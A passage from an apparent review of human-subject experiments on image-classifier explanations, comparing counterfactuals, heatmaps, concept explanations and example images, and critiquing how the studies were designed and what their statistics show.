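| Background (irrelevant) | 2.6% | 0.01 | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 3.5–3.6% | 0.00 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
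| All five | | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

The control group saw only the sorted grid, which showed 50 animals in five columns, ordered by the network's predictions from very confident Peeky to very confident Stretchy. The second group saw counterfactuals generated by the invertible network itself, with each row showing one animal changing step by step as its logit rose. The third group saw "concepts", patterns inside the network that an algorithm had found, displayed as highlighted regions on example images.

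Overall, counterfactuals did not do significantly better than the grid (p = 0.44). The difference of 3.7 percentage points amounts to about one extra correct answer for every five or six participants. The experiment rules out an effect close in size to the one on prediction in the X-ray study, but it does not prove that the two are equally good.

Results differed between the attributes, which the overall averages don't show. Everyone who saw counterfactuals recognised that the legs matter, and far more of them noticed the colour than people who saw the grid. Every column of the grid contains a mix of colours. Some participants reasoned that if colour mattered, all Peekies would have the same colour, and most of them missed that it did matter. A counterfactual keeps everything else about the animal nearly the same, so a change in colour stands out.

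Counterfactuals did worse than the grid on the background, because the counterfactual images changed it slightly. Sixt and colleagues trained a separate network to measure each attribute and found that, over a full row, the legs changed by 0.66 on average, the colour by 0.44 and the background by only 0.045. Even so, 21 participants noticed the background changing, and 12 of them concluded that it was relevant, which accounts for nearly all of the 13 wrong answers. The method does not use a separate generator, so one cannot have caused the background to change.

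These differences between attributes are less certain than the overall result. Sixt and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, but they preregistered only their main tests and not the comparisons for single attributes. They also excluded participants whose written answers showed a serious misunderstanding. This removed 18 of the 80 people in the counterfactual group and 9 of the 80 in the grid group, which may have favoured the counterfactuals.

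Participants who used the concept explanations scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They expected a relevant feature to stand out on its own, but the highlighting often covered the whole animal. Since colour and shape occupy the same pixels, no highlighted region can show which one matters. Heatmaps have the same limitation. Sixt and colleagues designed the animals partly to expose it, but they did not test LIME or a saliency map.

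### Radiologists and false alarms

*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) tested whether two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, could tell when to ignore a classifier. They judged 240 X-rays in which the classifier had detected one of six conditions. Half of the detections were false positives.

Each radiologist saw every X-ray twice. One viewing came with three saliency maps side by side: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. The other came with a short looping video in which the features that led to the detection gradually disappeared, along with a heatmap of the changes. An autoencoder kept the edits from being pixel changes too small to see. The radiologists rated their confidence in the network's prediction from 1 to 5.

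With the counterfactual, doctors' confidence in true positives rose by 0.15 points on average (p = 0.01). Their confidence in false positives rose by 0.04 points, which was not significant (p = 0.57). To be useful, an explanation must raise confidence in correct predictions more than in wrong ones, and here the difference was 0.11 points.

One significant result and one non-significant result do not show that the two differ. The standard deviations were 0.95 and 1.06, and there were 240 ratings of each kind. If the ratings were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

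$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95^2}{240} + \frac{1.06^2}{240}} \approx 0.09$$

A gap of at least 0.11 in either direction would then arise by chance nearly one time in four. The ratings also came from only two people, so they are weak evidence about radiologists in general.

The results were better for masses and for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. For masses, confidence rose by 0.25 in true positives and fell by 0.15 in false positives. For atelectasis, it rose by 0.23 and fell by 0.03. These were the best two of six results, and each is based on 40 ratings of correct predictions and 40 of incorrect ones, so they may be partly due to chance.

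Individual cases show how a counterfactual could help. The network sometimes mistook a port, a device implanted under the skin, for a mass, and the video made the mistake obvious because the port shrank. One radiologist also came to believe that the network was detecting pneumothorax, air around the lung, from the chest tube, which is a shortcut because the tube is a treatment for the condition. The radiologists still had difficulty detecting false positives, even with counterfactuals. Both found the videos more intuitive than the maps, but as with trust in LIME, a favourable impression of an explanation does not show that it improves people's judgments.

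### Teaching people to recognise birds

An explanation can also teach people the classifier's task. Goyal and colleagues trained 26 graduate students in machine learning to tell pairs of similar birds apart. Each session had 9 training images and 5 test images. When a student chose the wrong bird in training, one group learned only that the answer was wrong. Another group also saw a Grad-CAM map, and a third saw the counterfactual explanation, which marks a region in a picture of each bird. Nobody saw explanations during the test, so students could not use them to find the answer.

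| Feedback during training | Correct at the test |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 71.09% |
| Grad-CAM map | 74.29% |
| Counterfactual regions | 78.77% |

Accuracy was highest with counterfactuals, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The confidence level was 87 per cent for counterfactuals against no explanation and 51 per cent for counterfactuals against Grad-CAM, both below the usual standard of 95 per cent. The advantage over Grad-CAM was about one more correct answer per 22 questions. In a smaller test with 9 people who knew nothing about machine learning, accuracy was 61.7 per cent without explanations and 72.4 per cent with counterfactuals. Goyal and colleagues conclude that comparing counterfactuals with attributions needs further study.

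Any advantage of the counterfactuals may come partly from the layout. The counterfactual explanation pairs two birds and highlights the same kind of feature in both, whereas the Grad-CAM map marks a region in only one. A fairer comparison would have shown a Grad-CAM map on each bird. How well an explanation teaches is also only loosely related to how faithfully it describes the classifier. If the beak distinguishes two species, a box around it helps the student whether or not the classifier relies on the beak.

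Unedited examples can also help people understand a classifier. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,150 people drew everyday objects for a classifier to recognise. When it failed, some participants saw similar drawings of the same object, and others saw similar drawings from other classes, for instance a pear next to an avocado. Only the drawings from the same class improved people's understanding of the system. Drawings from other classes serve as a kind of counterfactual, but they are not edited versions of the participant's own drawing, so they may differ from it in many ways at once.

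### Counterfactuals that people draw themselves

Methods for generating counterfactuals are based on the assumption that the best explanation is a small change. Delaney and colleagues tested whether people make small changes when they produce counterfactuals themselves. They asked 42 computer science students to use a simple drawing tool to correct each of 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified. For example, they told a student that the program had mistaken a 5 for a 3 and asked the student to edit the image to help the program label it correctly. They told half of the students to make the smallest possible changes. A pilot study with 5 students used 30 misclassified doodles.

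The students, even those told to change as little as possible, made larger changes than three of the four algorithms. The network had mistaken one doodle of a helicopter for a mushroom. The students added rotor blades, while the algorithms altered a few scattered pixels or found no counterfactual.

Delaney and colleagues checked how clearly the edited images belonged to the intended class by running the network many times with randomly chosen parts switched off and averaging its probability for that class.

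| Source of the counterfactual | Digits | Doodles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| CEM, with an autoencoder | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| VLK, guided by typical members of the class | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Revise, with a generative model | 0.33 | 0.16 |

Delaney and colleagues conclude that people create counterfactuals that resemble typical members of the target class rather than images just across the decision boundary. Results on other measures of how well the images fit the data were less clear. For the doodles, Revise did better than the students on three of five such measures, although it produced no image for many of them.

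The conclusion fits the success of GANterfactual's exaggerated edits with lay people, but the experiment measures what people draw rather than what helps them understand a classifier. The instructions asked for an image that the program would label correctly, and the safest way to do that is to draw an unmistakable 5. The students also could not see how the network's output changed with their edits, so they could not find the decision boundary. Finally, the analysis compared each algorithm's image with the average of all the students' images for that item, and averaging many drawings may itself produce a more typical image.

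Counterfactuals drawn by people also do not show which features the classifier uses. If a network recognised helicopters by a watermark, people would still add rotor blades. Their images show which counterfactuals people find plausible, so a method that imitated them perfectly would hide shortcuts such as the watermark.

### What heatmaps add to the image and the label

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on people when they introduced it in 2016. They deliberately trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. According to *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), participants saw ten predictions and said whether they trusted the classifier, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions. Their trust in the classifier fell, as it should have. Alqaraawi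 and colleagues doubt that the result extends to more complex classifiers, since this one had two classes and a single obvious bias. Snow is also a shortcut that superpixels can mark well. Because the same people answered twice, some may have noticed the snow just by looking again.

In a harder test, Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar training images together with the network's answers. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps on those examples. Nobody saw a map for the new photograph itself, so the maps could not reveal the network's answer.

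Participants correctly predicted 60.7 per cent of the network's answers with maps and 55.1 per cent without them (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph in 14. Showing the network's scores for the ten most likely classes had no significant effect.

Both groups scored below the 71 per cent they would have achieved by answering "yes" every time. The network had detected the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, rightly in 6 and wrongly in 4, and missed it in the other 4. Participants did not know these proportions and tended to assume that the network was right. They expected a correct answer in 67.3 per cent of cases, but only 42.9 per cent were correct. Even with maps, they predicted only 49.2 per cent of the false detections and 43.8 per cent of the misses.

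The maps changed what people thought about. Participants listed features they believed the network used. In the group with maps, 83.9 per cent of the features named were things a map can mark, such as legs or an outline, compared with 54.6 per cent in the group without maps, who more often mentioned colour, background or image quality. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may distract users from properties of the whole image, which can matter just as much.

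In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen studied the more practical task of deciding whether a classifier's answer is right. They tested 320 lay users, about half on ImageNet photographs and half on photographs of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the photograph, the predicted label, a short definition and some examples of the predicted class, and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw one of four explanations. One of these, extremal perturbation, looks for the region of a fixed size that keeps the class score highest when everything else is hidden. The table shows the average percentage of correct decisions.

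| Shown in addition to the confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Map of the most eye-catching object | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three similar training images | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, the three similar training images from the predicted class helped most, and significantly more than Grad-CAM. The heatmaps did not differ significantly from one another. On dog breeds, no explanation helped, and people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or the similar images than with the confidence score alone. In a further test with 11 AI experts, similar images were again more useful than Grad-CAM on ImageNet.

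These averages give a lot of weight to difficult cases. The classifier got a third of the photographs right and the rest wrong, and half of those it got wrong were adversarial examples. If participants saw all the photographs equally often, someone who rejected every label would have scored 67 per cent, higher than any group scored on dog breeds.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore also calculated what the scores would be with natural photographs in their usual proportions. On ImageNet, a rule that accepts a label whenever the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.55 gets 80.79 per cent of decisions right. People with only the confidence score reached 84.79 per cent, and people with a heatmap did better still, up to 88.77 per cent. On dog breeds, a similar rule scored 81.14 per cent, and people did worse than the rule with or without heatmaps, probably because most people know what everyday objects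 look like but cannot tell similar breeds apart.

### Do automatic scores predict usefulness?

Researchers usually rank attribution methods by automatic scores, because experiments with people are slow and expensive. Delaney and colleagues cite a survey that found only 36 of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations included any test with users. Automatic scores would be a reasonable substitute for such tests if methods that score well also helped people more.

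Nguyen and colleagues found that three scores correlated poorly with how well people worked with the classifier. All three measure localisation, or whether a heatmap falls on the object, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The pointing game tests whether the heatmap's brightest point lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object, and the other two measure how much the highlighted area overlaps with the box. The experiment did not test whether deletion, insertion or μFidelity correlates with people's performance, so it provides no direct evidence about those scores.

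Some indirect evidence comes from the map of the most eye-catching object, which a separate network made without using the classifier. The map could therefore explain the classifier's decisions only by coincidence. People did about as well with it as with Grad-CAM on both sets of photographs. On dog breeds, they did significantly better with it than with extremal perturbation, which does depend on the classifier. So in this task, deriving a heatmap from the classifier did not make it more useful.

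Faithfulness might not help here, as one of the test images illustrates. It shows a bee-eater, a colourful bird, which the classifier labelled "lorikeet", another colourful bird. If the classifier relied on the bird and ignored the background, a faithful map would highlight the bird, just as it would if the label were right. The map would show the user where the evidence is, but not whether it is evidence for a lorikeet. Pictures of real lorikeets help with that, but only if the user can see the difference between the two birds.

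The experiment with Peeky and Stretchy suggests the same for counterfactuals. The invertible network's counterfactuals would have a nearly perfect flip rate by construction, but people who saw them did not do significantly better overall than people who saw a sorted grid. A change of 0.045 in the background misled some of the people who saw the counterfactuals, and a flip rate does not measure this kind of error.

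Automatic scores still have some value. A method with a poor deletion score may be unfaithful, and an unfaithful explanation can mislead a user who finds it convincing. But a good score doesn't establish whether anyone can use the explanation, or for which task.

### Why the results conflict

Counterfactuals look far better than heatmaps in one experiment and barely better than a grid of pictures in another. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the participants' tasks and the baselines.

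| Study | Task | Did people see an explanation of the image they were tested on? | Control group without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertes and colleagues | Predict the classifier's answer | Yes | No |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | Predict the classifier's answer | No, only of similar images | Yes |
| Sixt and colleagues | Say which attributes matter | No test images | Yes, a sorted grid |
| *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* | Rate confidence in a prediction | Yes | No |
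| Goyal and colleagues | Recognise birds from memory | No | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Decide whether a label is right | Yes | Yes, confidence score only |

The two experiments on predicting a classifier's answers set different tasks. In the first, participants saw an explanation of the image they were asked about, and counterfactuals had an advantage of about 1.5 standard deviations over heatmaps. In the second, the explanations covered only other images, and heatmaps raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, or about half a standard deviation, over no heatmaps. The second experiment did not test counterfactuals, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Its participants had to apply what they had learned to new images and could not simply read the answer off an explanation. A user who wants to know how a classifier will behave in future is in the same position.

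An experiment's choice of classifier can also favour one kind of explanation, depending on which features the classifier uses. A counterfactual can show a change in the opacity of the lungs or the colour of an animal, which a heatmap cannot. LIME can easily mark the snow behind a wolf because the snow is a separate region.

Comparing two explanations shows which is better, but only a control group can show whether either is useful. In the experiment with artificial animals, counterfactuals scored 84.5 per cent and concepts 32.2 per cent, but the control, a sorted grid that requires only the network's outputs, scored 80.8 per cent. Similarly, three training images helped ImageNet users more than any heatmap did. The X-ray experiments had no such control, so we don't know how well their participants would have done with a few sorted X-rays.

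People who know the subject can make better use of an explanation. Lay users could check the labels of everyday objects but not those of dog breeds, where extra information sometimes made their decisions worse. Sixt and colleagues controlled for prior knowledge by inventing animals and training every participant to recognise them. This makes their results easier to interpret, but the results do not show how a specialist would combine an explanation with years of experience.

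Specialists may also need different explanations from lay people. The lay participants in the pneumonia study benefited from edits strong enough to see without training. A radiologist already knows what opacity looks like and needs to find out whether the network is responding to the disease or to a chest tube, so a subtle edit that changes only what the network uses would be more valuable than a dramatic one. The only experiment with radiologists described here had two participants and measured their confidence, not their diagnoses.
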